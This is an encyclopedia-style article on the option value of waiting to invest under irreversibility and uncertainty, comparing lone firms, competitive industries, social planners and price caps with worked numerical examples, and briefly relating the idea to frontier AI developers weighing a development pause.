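# The option value of waiting in competitive and oligopolistic industries

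## What is the option value of waiting?

The option value of waiting is what an investor gains from being able to postpone an irreversible decision. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel collapses, the owner cannot get the money back, because the only possible buyers are other steel companies facing the same collapse. An investor who can delay building can watch the market first and build only if conditions are good, but gives up the option to wait once the plant is built. Economists call this kind of investment opportunity a real option because it resembles a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset of fluctuating value at a fixed price.

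In an early version of the idea, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued in 1974 that a cost-benefit analysis of paving over wild land should count the lost chance to decide later as a cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived an explicit formula for when to invest and found that, for reasonable numbers, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the standard textbook. The basic theory assumes that only one firm can make the investment. Most firms have rivals who can make the same investment, and economists have disagreed about how much of the value of waiting remains in that case.

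Many investments less specialized than a steel plant are also irreversible. Office equipment, trucks and computers can be used in many industries, but they resell for well below their purchase price, even when new, because buyers suspect they are defective. Firms also can't recover what they spend on advertising, or on hiring and training, so even a new employee is a partly irreversible investment.

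### A factory this year or next

Pindyck's simplest illustration is a widget factory. It costs $800, has no resale value, and produces one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year.

If the firm builds today, it collects $100 now and an average of $100 in every later year. That stream is worth $1,100, so the net present value is $300, and the firm should build under the rule taught in most business-school courses (invest when net present value is positive). The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. If the price has gone down, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm keeps its $800. Half of $850, discounted by one year,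 is $386, which is $86 more than the firm gains by building today.

The $86 combines one loss and two gains. By waiting, the firm gives up its first $100 of revenue. But paying the $800 a year later saves $72.70 in present value, and avoiding an even chance of a $250 loss is worth $113.60 today. If the firm could not avoid that loss, waiting would leave it about $27 worse off.

Pindyck also counts the lost option as a cost. Building today gives up an option worth $386, so the full cost of the factory is $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 it is worth. The firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642 or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because a firm that sold its widgets forward on a futures market would fix the value of building today at the same $300 and would still do better to wait. A firm that had to choose between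 building now and never building should build now, so the extra $86 from waiting comes entirely from the right to delay.

For waiting to have option value, information must also arrive without the firm paying for it. Pindyck changes the example so that the firm can build only this year, at a cost of $1,200, but can first spend $50 on research that reveals next year's price. Building without the research would lose $100 on average, while paying for it and building only on good news would gain $150 on average. In this case the firm learns by spending money rather than by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this distinction central to its model of how companies adopt AI. A company can wait to see how the technology develops before it pays for full deployment, but it has to run a pilot to learn how to use the technology in its own organisation.

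### The single firm's trigger

Real prices do not settle down after a year. The standard model lets the price p wander for ever as a geometric Brownian motion:

dp = μp dt + σp dz

Over a short interval dt, the proportional change in the price is the drift, μ dt, plus a random shock, σ dz. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks, and dz is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, independently across intervals. Because the shocks are proportional to the price, the price never falls below zero. The firm knows the current price but is uncertain about future prices. The variance of the logarithm of the price T years ahead is σ²T, so this uncertainty grows with the horizon.

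The firm can choose when to pay a sunk cost I for one unit of capacity, which then produces one unit of output a year forever at no running cost. With a discount rate r above μ, the finished plant is worth p/(r − μ). A firm that ignored the option to wait would therefore invest as soon as the price reached (r − μ)I, which is called the break-even or Marshallian trigger.

To find the better rule, let F(p) be the value of the option while the firm still holds it. An unused option pays no income, so its expected rise in value must supply the whole return r. Itô's lemma, the rule for differentiating a function of a randomly moving quantity, gives that expected rise as μpF′ + ½σ²p²F″ per unit of time. The term in F″ is the contribution of randomness: when the value curve bends upward, a swing up adds more than an equal swing down takes away. Setting the expected rise equal to rF gives

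½σ²p²F″ + μpF′ − rF = 0.

A power of the price solves this equation. Substituting F = A·p^β and cancelling common factors leaves a quadratic for the exponent:

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0.

The equation has one root above 1 and one below 0. A negative power would make the option's value rise without limit as the price fell towards zero, where the option should be worthless, so the solution uses only the root above 1. From here on, β means that root.

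The constant A and the trigger p* are still unknown, and two conditions at the trigger fix them. At p* the firm gives up the option and receives the plant less its cost, so the two must be worth the same. This is value matching:

A·p*^β = p*/(r − μ) − I.

The two value curves must also have the same slope where they meet, which is smooth pasting:

βA·p*^(β − 1) = 1/(r − μ).

If they met at a kink, the firm could do better by investing at a slightly different price, and p* would not be the best trigger after all. Dividing the value-matching equation by the smooth-pasting equation removes A and leaves p*/β = p* − (r − μ)I, or

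p* = (r − μ)I · β/(β − 1).

The firm therefore waits until it reaches a trigger equal to the break-even trigger multiplied by β/(β − 1), a factor that is always more than 1. Waiting is more valuable when β is lower. McDonald and Siegel write the same rule in terms of the plant's value V, so that the firm invests when V reaches βI/(β − 1).

Suppose r = 4%, μ = 0, σ = 20% and I = 100. The quadratic becomes β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2. The break-even trigger is 4 and the optimal trigger is 8, a price at which the plant is worth 200. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in the working-paper version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the rule of thumb that, with no drift and σ² equal to the discount rate, a firm should invest when the project is worth twice its cost. A volatility of 20% is not extreme. Pindyck remarks that in volatile markets the yearly standard deviation of a project's value can easily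 exceed 20 or 30%.

The plan to invest is worth more with a trigger price of 8 than with one of 6 or 12. Suppose the price is now 4 and the firm plans to invest when the price first reaches C. The plan is worth (25C − 100) × (4/C)². The first factor is the net gain on the day of investing, and the second is the present value of one dollar payable on that day, allowing for the chance that the price never reaches C. The plan is worth 22.2 if C is 6, 25 if C is 8, and 22.2 again if C is 12. Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the choice as a trade-off between a larger net benefit and a longer wait for it. A monopolist faces a similar trade-off, since a higher price means fewer sales. The firm's margin at the trigger, (V* − I)/V*, equals 1/β, just as a monopolist's margin equals one over the elasticity of demand.

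The example has one more parameter, the price elasticity of demand γ = 1.5, which matters only once there are other firms. Industry demand follows P = X·Q^(−1/γ), where P is the price, X is the randomly changing strength of demand and Q is the industry's total capacity. One per cent more capacity lowers the price by about two-thirds of a per cent. As long as Q is constant, the price moves in proportion to X and the single-firm model applies.

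### More volatility, more waiting

Changing σ and leaving everything else in the example alone gives these results.

| Volatility σ | β | Trigger price | Plant's value at the trigger | Option's value when the price is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.37 | 5.7 | 142 | 13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 8.0 | 200 | 25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 11.1 | 276 | 36 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 14.9 | 373 | 45 |

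The break-even trigger is 4 in every row because average future revenue does not depend on σ. Higher volatility raises the option's value but makes the firm less willing to use it, so a company can become more valuable while it invests less. Pindyck sees this in the oil industry of the mid-1980s. Oil prices fell, but uncertainty about them rose, and companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

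Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, extends the argument from whole projects to each extra unit of capacity, and concludes that options to grow should often make up more than half of a firm's market value. Pindyck cites estimates that existing capital accounted for half of market value or less for most of 15 firms, and for only a fifth to a third in electronics and computers. These figures are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it, since growth prospects raise share prices under almost any theory. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, adds that firms wait to invest until the price is well above long-run average cost and then stay in business through long periods of losses, which is harder to explain with the ordinary investment rule. In a 1990 survey, Pindyck acknowledged that the theory was far ahead of the evidence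 on how large these effects are.

### The assumption of exclusivity

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm can wait as long as it likes and that what other firms build does not affect the price. McDonald and Siegel call the investor in their leading case a franchise monopolist, protected from competition by a patent or a trade secret. Pindyck's 1986 paper adds that land, mineral reserves, expertise, reputation and market position can also give a firm an opportunity that others lack. Without such protection, the opportunity may not be an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the management literature that an option requires a credible right to wait, and that many sequential decisions are not options.

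McDonald and Siegel account for rivals indirectly, in two ways. First, the project's value can drift downward, since it tends to shrink as competitors gradually enter. If the value in the running example fell by an average of 5% a year, β would rise to 4 and the firm would invest when the project was worth 1.33 times its cost instead of twice. Second, the opportunity may suddenly become worthless because a rival brings out a better product. A constant yearly chance of this has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate on the option. With an 8% yearly chance of losing the opportunity before using it (and no danger to a plant already built), β becomes 3 and the trigger price drops from 8 to 6.

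These calculations show why many people expect competition to erode the value of waiting, but they assume that rivals enter regardless of the price and have no option to wait. Once rivals can also choose when to invest, the price depends on every firm's choices, and the single-firm formula is no longer enough to determine whether competition erodes that value.

### Three things called the value of waiting

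Writers use the phrase "value of waiting" for three different quantities, and with rivals about they need not move together.

One is how long firms delay investing. The trigger measures this delay as a price, 8 against a break-even level of 4, rather than as a length of time. With no drift, a price that starts at 4 has only an even chance of ever reaching 8, so half of all such firms would wait forever.

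The right to wait also brings its owner a profit. A convenient measure of this profit is the option premium, which is the net present value of one more unit of capacity at the moment of investing, divided by the unit's cost. The net present value takes rivals' future investment into account, but the lone firm has no rivals. It pays 100 for a plant worth 200, so its premium is 100%. In general, its premium is 1/(β − 1).

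Finally, society as a whole gains when irreversible projects happen at the right time, even if nobody profits from the delay. McDonald and Siegel open their 1982 paper with the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government can always revisit a decision not to build, so it should begin work only once the benefits exceed the costs by a definite margin.

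When a lone firm bears all the costs of its project and collects all the benefits, the private and social gains from waiting are the same. At a price of 4, the right to wait is worth 25 to the firm and 25 to society. Under competition the two gains can differ, because firms in a perfectly competitive industry may wait for the same price of 8 and still earn nothing from having waited. If a project threatens people who have no share in it, a trigger that suits the investor can be far too low for everyone else.

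That last possibility is one reason the question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models or ones close to them, might gain from waiting to learn whether a system is safe before they build or release it. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, one of these developers, wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and safety research could keep up. But each developer has rivals, and Dawn quoted the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to slow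 development. The signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single laboratory from slowing down by itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) writes that the prospect of coming second "compresses the value of waiting". Tan's model has two players and a winner-take-all prize, and the answer may be different for several developers who share a market.

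## Why do competitive firms still wait, and is their timing efficient?

Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that the best rule for a solitary firm facing a price it cannot influence can also be the best rule for firms in a competitive industry, even though their combined investment helps to determine the price. In the running example, firms still wait for a price of 8 when anyone willing to pay 100 can build the plant. The fear of losing their place to a rival does not lead them to enter at 7, then at 6, and eventually at the break-even price of 4.

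Leahy's industry contains a continuum of firms, each so small that its own entry has no effect on the price. Every firm can pay a sunk cost to enter, more firms are always ready to do so, and capacity comes in increments as small as anyone likes at a constant cost per unit. (Leahy's firms can also pay to leave. The plants in the running example have no running costs, so their owners never want to.)

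While nobody is building, capacity is fixed and the price moves in proportion to demand, as it did for the single firm. Once the price reaches the level at which firms enter, they respond to any further rise in demand by adding just enough capacity to keep the price at that level. Suppose this level is 8, the price is already there, and demand grows by 10%. With γ = 1.5, capacity grows by about 15% and the price stays at 8. If demand then drops by 10%, the new plants keep producing and the price falls to 7.2. No one builds again until demand passes its previous peak. Economists call this a reflected price because it moves randomly below a ceiling it cannot pass.

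Firms wait because of this ceiling. When demand is strong, new entrants take away the gain, but when demand is weak, nobody leaves and the owners of existing plants bear the whole loss. A firm that enters at a price of 4 should therefore expect the average future price to be below 4, and should expect to lose money.

### The price at which entry pays

Let C be the ceiling, and let v(p) be the value of one unit of capacity already in place when the price is p. The owner receives p a year in income plus any change in the plant's value, and together these must give the required return r. Below the ceiling the price is still a geometric Brownian motion, so

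½σ²p²v″ + μpv′ − rv + p = 0.

This is the equation for the single firm's option with the income p added. Its solution is

v(p) = p/(r − μ) + B·p^β.

The first term is what the plant would be worth if no one else ever entered. The second corrects for future entry, which lowers that value, so B is negative. As before, β is the root greater than 1.

To find B, consider a plant when the price is at the ceiling. Over a short time dt a random price moves by an amount of order √dt, which is far larger than dt when dt is small. At the ceiling the price can move only downwards. If v were still sloping upwards there, the owner would face an expected loss of order √dt, and the plant's income over the same interval, which is only of order dt, could not make up for it. The slope at the ceiling must therefore be zero:

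1/(r − μ) + βB·C^(β − 1) = 0.

Multiplying by C/β gives B·C^β = −C/(β(r − μ)), so a plant at the ceiling is worth

v(C) = (C/(r − μ)) · (β − 1)/β.

With β = 2, the prospect of entry halves a plant's value when the price is at its highest. In *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, Novy-Marx (2009) derives the same kind of discount for an industry whose plants wear out.

Free entry then determines C. In the running example v(C) is 12.5 × C. If firms entered at 6, each would pay 100 for a plant worth 75, and they would do better to stay out. If they all held back until 10, the plants would be worth 125, and outsiders would come in earlier to collect the difference. Only at 8 is the plant worth exactly what it costs. In general, setting v(C) equal to I gives

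p* = (r − μ)I · β/(β − 1).

This is the competitive trigger, and it is identical to the single firm's. *Price Cap Regulation and Investment Incentives Under Demand Uncertainty* (Roques and Savva, 2006), a study of electricity markets, uses this formula as its competitive benchmark.

The undercutting argument fails because entering at a price of 7 is unprofitable. With the price ceiling at 8, a firm that enters at 7 gets a plant worth 98.4, which is less than it costs to build. If the whole industry entered at 7, each plant would be worth only 87.5. A firm gains nothing by entering before its rivals, since they can still enter later and lower its price.

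Part of the gap between the competitive trigger and the break-even trigger can exist without uncertainty. If demand grows at a constant, certain rate μ, then β = r/μ and p* = rI. Entry then keeps the price at p* forever, so a plant has to earn the full interest on its cost from the start. The break-even trigger, (r − μ)I, is lower because it is calculated as if the price will keep growing. In the running example μ is zero, so the whole gap comes from uncertainty.

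### Two mistakes that cancel

The two triggers seem to match by coincidence, because the firms enter at 8 for different reasons. The lone firm could invest profitably from 4 upwards but does better by keeping its option open until 8. The competitive firm has no profit to wait for, but it would lose money by entering below 8.

Leahy's explanation uses a myopic firm, which plans as if no one will invest after it. Baldursson and Karatzas (1997), in *Irreversible investment and industry equilibrium*, call this firm a strange construct, since it understands the rest of the economy and is irrational only about its own industry. It believes it faces the single firm's problem, so it enters at 8. A firm that correctly forecasts its rivals' entry also enters at 8.

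The myopic firm makes two mistakes. It thinks a new plant is worth p/(r − μ), when future entry will make it worth less, and it thinks its right to wait is valuable, when free entry has made that right worthless. In the running example the mistakes have these sizes:

| Price | Building now, as the myopic firm sees it | Waiting, as the myopic firm sees it | Building now, in fact | Waiting, in fact |
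|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 56.25 | −6.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The myopic firm overestimates the value of both entering and waiting by the same amount, which is 25 at a price of 4, 56.25 at 6, and 100 at 8. In general, this amount is A·p^β, the value of the lone firm's option, which equals I/(β − 1) at the trigger. Because the two errors are equal, they don't change which choice is worth more, so the myopic firm still enters at the right time.

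The cancellation holds even if rivals enter at a price other than 8, so a firm's beliefs about its rivals affect how much profit it expects but not when it should invest. Suppose a small firm with a permanent right to build believes the rest of the industry will keep the price below some other ceiling C. The correction for future entry, B·p^β, has the same mathematical form as the value of an option, so it appears in both the value of building and the value of waiting, and drops out when the firm compares them. If the firm expects a ceiling of 16, its best plan is to enter at 8, which gives it a gain of 50 on the day it invests. If it expects a ceiling of 10, it should still enter at 8, but the gain is 20. With a ceiling of 8, the gain is zero.

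A firm deciding whether to enter today or a little later has to compare the income it would miss by waiting with the interest it would save on the cost of the plant. Capacity that rivals add after the later date lowers the firm's income equally in either case, so it does not affect the choice.

Kardaras, Pavlis and Zervos (2025), in *A Dynamic Competitive Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Capacity Investment with Stochastic Demand*, find the same independence among price-taking producers that differ in starting capacity, discount rate, production cost and expansion cost. Each producer gets diminishing returns from expanding, and does best to expand only when the price sets a new record, by an amount that depends on the record and on its own costs. This remains its best plan when the other producers follow a different rule, as long as that rule also depends on the highest price so far. The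 price has no fixed ceiling, because producers need higher and higher prices to keep expanding.

Ignoring competitors is harmless only if the firm also values its option to wait. A firm that both ignored future entry and followed the business-school rule would enter at 4. If all firms did so, they would pay 100 for plants worth 50. L'Huillier and Lopez (2025, *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*) add firms that systematically underestimate their competitors' investment to a standard business-cycle model, and find that these firms invest too much at first and too little later. Leahy's result is about the timing of irreversible entry and does not imply that firms can generally ignore rivals.

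### Waiting without profit

Competitive firms still wait to invest, even though perfect competition eliminates the profit they get from the right to wait. The literature often describes this outcome as a return to investing at zero net present value, which is easy to misread as a return to the break-even trigger. For example, Steg (2009) writes in *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly* that perfect competition completely eliminates the option value of waiting, which is true of the profit from the right to wait.

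The confusion comes from two ways of calculating net present value. An analyst who projects today's price of 8 into the future values the plant at 200 and finds a net present value of 100. Allowing for future entry lowers the value to 100 and the net present value to zero. The competitive firm therefore follows the zero-net-present-value rule, but appears to break it by a wide margin if the calculation leaves out its rivals' future investment.

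Roques and Savva call β/(β − 1) the "option value multiplier", a name that also fits competitive industries poorly. It comes from single-firm theory, where the multiplier reflects the option a firm gives up by investing. In a competitive industry the multiplier is just as large, but no firm owns an option worth anything. Baldursson and Karatzas note that a firm with the right to enter is indifferent between entering and keeping its money in bonds.

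A plant built when the price is 8 earns 8 a year on a cost of 100, twice the interest rate of 4%. With the ceiling in place, the plant is never worth more than the 100 it cost, and if the price drops to 4 it is worth 75. The high income in good years compensates the owner for these capital losses, so it need not be the profit of a cartel. Firms hold out for a price of 8 because they expect the good and bad years together to be worth as much as a guaranteed income of 4 a year.

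The lone firm and the competitive industry therefore have the same trigger of 8, but the lone firm's option premium is 100% and the competitive firm's is zero.

The lone firm in this comparison can build only one small unit and cannot affect the price. A monopolist that owned the whole industry would wait for more than 8, because each new plant would lower the price it received for its existing plants' output.

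### The planner's answer

To judge whether it is wasteful for an industry to leave demand unmet when the price is 7 and a plant would break even on an average price of 4, we can consider a planner who decides when to build every plant. The planner wants to maximise total surplus, which is what consumers would be willing to pay for the output minus the cost of the plants. The price consumers pay is a transfer to the firms and doesn't affect the total.

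The area under the demand curve up to Q is what consumers would pay for the industry's output at any moment. One more unit of capacity adds to that area a thin strip whose height is the market price. The planner therefore values a marginal plant's output at the price a firm would receive for it.

Baldursson and Karatzas turn this observation into a proof. Picture the possible units of capacity standing in a line, in the order in which the industry will build them (an image that they credit to Roy Radner). Unit q adds a strip of height X·q^(−1/γ). That height depends on the state of demand and on the unit's place in the line, but not on how many units come after it. If the planner builds unit q at time τ(q), its expected contribution to total surplus is

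E[ ∫ e^(−rt)·X(t)·q^(−1/γ) dt − e^(−rτ(q))·I ],

where the integral runs from τ(q) onwards. The total gain from expanding the industry is the sum of these contributions, so the planner can choose the best date for each unit separately. But the best date for unit q is also the solution to the problem of a myopic firm that expects capacity to stay at q for ever. The answer is to build when X·q^(−1/γ) reaches 8. Units further down the line have lower strips and reach 8 later, so the separate answers fit together into one plan. X·q^(−1/γ) is also the market price when capacity is q, which means that the planner adds capacity whenever the price reaches 8, exactly as the competitive industry does.

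The myopic firm doesn't anticipate later entry, so it gets future prices wrong, but it measures a plant's value to society correctly. Later entry lowers the income of existing plants, and consumers gain whatever the owners lose, so the planner also leaves this transfer out of the plant's value.

The right to wait has a large value in a competitive industry, but consumers, not the firms that wait, receive all of it. In the running example, with one unit of capacity and a price of 4, the myopic firm thinks an option on the next unit is worth 25 and, by the same calculation, an option on unit q is worth 25·q^(−4/3). Adding these up over all the units beyond the first gives 75, which is the true social gain from being able to expand the industry at the right times. The gain would be only 66.7 if firms entered whenever the price reached 6, and the same if they entered whenever it reached 12. With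 a trigger of 4 it would be zero, because the firms that built the plants would lose as much as consumers gained from lower prices.

The link between competition and planning predates the theory of real options. Lucas and Prescott (1971), in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, studied an industry of many small firms that face random demand and know the true probabilities of future prices. They proved that the industry has exactly one equilibrium, which maximises expected discounted consumer surplus net of the cost of investment. They solved the planner's problem to find out how the market would behave, because a problem with a single decision-maker is easier to solve, and remarked that the result's significance for welfare was not important for their purposes.

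Leahy derived the myopia result without using a planner, and Kenneth Arrow had found a similar result in 1968 for a world without uncertainty. Baldursson and Karatzas proved that the planner, the myopic firm and the rational firm all choose the same moment to invest. Their proof allows demand to depend on its entire history, not only on its current level as in a geometric Brownian motion, and allows running costs and the cost of entry to be random too. They also extend the proof to plants that wear out or become more or less productive at random.

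Steg's 2009 paper contains a shorter proof. A planner following the best plan can never gain by adding one more small unit, which is equivalent to the condition that no outside firm can profit by entering. When the planner does build, the last unit must be worth exactly its cost, which is equivalent to zero profit for the firms that enter. A competitive equilibrium therefore satisfies the planner's conditions for the best plan. Because each extra unit adds less surplus than the one before, only one plan can satisfy these conditions.

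### What the result requires

The proof depends on firms taking the price as given. A large firm has a reason to hold back, to protect the income from plants it already owns, and may also have a reason to build early to discourage others. Steg (2024) explains in *Strategic Irreversible Investment* that once firms respond to each other's capacity, ignoring future investment is no longer the best policy, because what a firm builds today changes what its rivals build later.

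Firms must also be able to build in small increments, although large plants by themselves cause little inefficiency. If each new plant added 10% to the industry's capacity, entry would lower the price instead of holding it steady. With free entry, the price in the running example would climb to 8.26 before the next plant arrived, and then drop to 7.75. A planner who had to build in the same large steps would build at almost exactly the same price. The more serious problem with large plants is that the industry may have room for only a few owners, who are unlikely to take the price as given.

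Efficiency does not require a constant construction cost either. The competitive trigger is proportional to I, the cost of a plant, so it changes when that cost changes. This can happen in Dangl and Ghoddusi's *Hedging Effect of Low-Quality Capital Assets in Competitive Industries*, where supply and demand determine the price of capital goods. In Lucas and Prescott's model, the industry pays more for capacity when it expands quickly, and its investment is still efficient.

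The firms in these models maximise expected value, which Lucas and Prescott acknowledge in a footnote implies that shareholders are indifferent to risk. If shareholders do care about risk, they suggest, the efficiency result still holds as long as people can trade claims that pay out in each possible state of demand, because the probabilities in the model can then stand for the market prices of those claims. Where people cannot insure themselves in this way, the proof no longer shows that competitive timing is the best available.

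The price must also reflect everything people gain or lose from a plant. If building it harms outsiders, a competitive firm would ignore damage that a planner would count.

A less obvious condition is that all firms observe the same demand and learn about it at the same speed whether or not anyone invests. In many new industries, however, the first plant shows whether the technology works or whether customers want the product. Its owner pays for information that other firms get free, so each firm would rather let another go first, and the industry may wait too long. *Competitive Information Discovery* (2025) treats such spillovers as a familiar source of inefficiency and adds a different one. Firms may hold mistaken expectations about prices that discourage them from looking for the evidence that would correct those expectations.

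Baldursson and Karatzas identify one more exception but do not prove it. Their results still hold if the total amount the industry can ever invest is limited, provided that plants last for ever. If plants wear out under such a limit, one firm's investment seems to impose a cost on the others. The planner and the firms then face different problems, and myopic behaviour is no longer optimal.

### When a regulator caps the price

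During a boom, firms in the running example charge 8 for something that costs 4 to supply in the long run, and earn twice the normal return. A regulator could easily conclude that they are exploiting their customers and cap the price. *Irreversible Investment with Price Ceilings* (Dixit, 1991) analyses the effects of such a cap in a competitive industry.

Under a price cap, the price that would balance supply and demand becomes a shadow price. A plant earns the shadow price when it is below the cap, and the cap otherwise. Repeating the earlier derivation with this income, again requiring zero slope and zero profit at entry, gives the shadow price at which firms build. In the running example, with a cap c between 4 and 8, firms build when the shadow price reaches c²/(2c − 8).

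| Price cap | Shadow price at which firms build | Capacity once demand has reached a given peak, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 84% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 51% |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 25% |
| 4 | never | no new plants |

A price cap of 8 or more has no effect, because entry already keeps the price from rising above 8. A lower cap removes some of the income firms need from good years without reducing their losses in bad years, so they wait until demand is so strong that they can count on earning the capped price for a long time. As the cap approaches the long-run average cost, Dixit writes, "investors want to be assured that this state of affairs will last almost forever". At a cap of 4, a plant would earn a normal return only if the price never fell, so nobody builds.

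The efficiency proof fails under a price cap because it assumes that the planner and the firm value a plant using the same output price. If the cap is 5 and consumers would pay 12 for another unit of output, the planner counts all 12, but the firm can collect only 5. Some customers who would pay for a new plant therefore go without, even though every firm is small and entry is free.

Roques and Savva show how large the regulator's error could be in electricity generation. They assume that capacity costs $600 per kilowatt, demand grows by 3% a year and the discount rate is 8%. If demand volatility is about 32%, a regulator who treats demand as certain and sets the cap at the break-even price will set it 67% below the competitive trigger. They find that a cap can speed up investment when a few large firms hold back capacity to raise the price, but that the best cap is still the competitive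 trigger, which already includes the factor β/(β − 1) for uncertainty.

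## Which kinds of uncertainty make a competitive industry wait?

So far, every firm in the running example has faced the same uncertain demand. A firm may also be unsure whether a new technology will work for anyone, or whether its own plant will perform well. Caballero and Pindyck (1996), in *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution*, put these uncertainties into one model of a competitive industry. They found that uncertainty shared by all firms makes the industry wait, but uncertainty about a single plant has no effect in the basic version of the model.

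The industry consists of a very large number of small productive units, each either a whole firm or one plant of a larger firm. Caballero and Pindyck (1992), an earlier version with the same title, suggest thinking of coffee trees. Anyone can add a unit by paying a sunk cost F, and investors care only about expected profit. Demand for the product and the average productivity of the units both change at random, and each unit's own productivity varies randomly around that average. Every unit has the same chance h of failing each year, as a tree might die.

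Shared changes in productivity affect revenue in the same way as changes in demand, but usually less strongly. If demand rises by 10%, every unit's revenue rises by 10% until new units arrive. If every unit becomes 10% more productive, the extra output lowers the price, so revenue per unit rises by less. With γ = 1.5 it rises by only about 3%, and with γ = 1 it does not rise at all.

### Entry removes only the good outcomes

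Suppose the price is at its ceiling of 8 and a plant produces one unit of output. A shock is about to raise or lower the plant's income by half, with equal probability. If the shock affects only this plant's productivity, its income becomes 12 or 4, which is still 8 on average. Outsiders do not enter in response to the higher income, because they cannot expect to have the same luck.

If the shock affects demand instead, new plants keep the price from rising above 8, so the plant's income becomes 8 or 4, an average of 6. With shared shocks, a firm's expected income falls from the day it enters, so it needs a higher income at entry to recover its costs.

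Caballero and Pindyck calculate how high that income must be. Firms enter when the revenue of an average unit reaches U, so U/F is the yearly return, as a share of cost, that they require before they will invest. Assume that demand grows at an average rate α with volatility σ, and that the industry's average productivity is constant, as in their calculations.

While nobody enters, failures shrink capacity at the rate h, which raises the price by h/γ a year. Revenue per surviving unit therefore drifts upward at μ = α + h/γ. An owner discounts that revenue at r + h, because the income stops if the unit fails. With these changes, the earlier derivation of the competitive trigger goes through as before and gives

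U/F = (r + h − μ) · β/(β − 1),

where β is now the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − (r + h) = 0.

The volatility of a unit's own productivity appears nowhere in the rule.

This example uses Caballero and Pindyck's values for US manufacturing: a discount rate of 6%, a failure rate of 3%, demand growth of 2% and a demand elasticity of 2. With these values, revenue per unit drifts upward at 3.5% a year between entries. If volatility is 10%, the quadratic becomes β² + 6β − 18 = 0, so β = 2.20 and the required return is 5.5% × 1.84, or 10.1%. The table shows the same calculation at other volatilities, for a unit that costs 100.

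| Volatility σ | β | Yearly revenue at entry | Expected yearly revenue in the distant future, if the unit survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| 15% | 1.96 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 1.78 | 12.6 | 5.4 |

Without volatility, entry would hold revenue at 9 a year forever, which covers 6 of interest and 3 for the risk of failure. In the other rows, revenue starts above 9 and is expected to end below it, but its present value still equals that of a steady 9 a year. Greater volatility makes the expected decline steeper and so raises starting revenue.

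Caballero and Pindyck also simulate the same history of demand at two levels of volatility. With the higher volatility, prices fall further in recessions but are generally higher in good times. Firms that fear a deep recession invest less during the boom, so the industry is smaller and each unit earns more.

A higher failure rate raises the return an investor requires by shortening the expected life of its own unit, but it also lowers that return by removing rivals' units, which lifts the price. Caballero and Pindyck find that the effect on the investor's own unit is larger for most plausible parameter values. Rivals' failures help less when demand is more elastic, because the price then rises by less.

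### Why good news does not matter to a firm that can wait

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already found a different asymmetry between good and bad outcomes for a single investor. Under Bernanke's rule, the investor should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will soon prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Possible good news does not enter the rule, because an investor who waits can still invest when good news comes.

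In the widget factory example, waiting was worth $86 more than building at once when the price could rise to $150 or fall to $50. If the good price were $500 instead, building today would be worth $2,050 and waiting $2,136, so the difference would still be $86. If the bad price were lower than $50, the difference would grow. The advantage of waiting therefore depends on the bad price but not the good one, which economists call the bad news principle.

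*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the principle to a price that moves up and down in steps indefinitely, and uses it to give a short proof of Leahy's theorem. The proof works because other firms' entry cuts off only prices above the trigger, and those prices don't affect a firm's choice between entering now and waiting for the next step up.

Maoz's argument is compatible with Caballero and Pindyck's explanation of the high trigger by the loss of good outcomes, because the two address different questions. The bad news principle concerns the choice between investing now and investing later, which makes the lone firm wait. Caballero and Pindyck ask when entry breaks even, and high prices matter for that because they affect how much a plant is worth.

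### Luck that belongs to one plant

A coffee grower who does not know whether a tree will yield more or less than the average still expects the average. Revenue is proportional to yield, so greater variation between trees changes neither the expected revenue nor the price at which planting pays. In the 1992 version of their paper, Caballero and Pindyck call this result extreme and explain that it rests on the assumption that entrants cannot select their own luck. If growers could test sites before planting, they would plant only the better ones and might have a reason to wait for the results.

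The result also depends on owners being unable to respond to their luck after entering. A grower who can hire extra pickers for a heavy crop and fewer for a light one gains more in a good year than she loses in a bad one. So does a firm that can shut down temporarily when the price does not cover its running costs. In these cases, for an industry of a given size, more unit-specific uncertainty raises the expected value of a new unit, so firms enter at a lower price.

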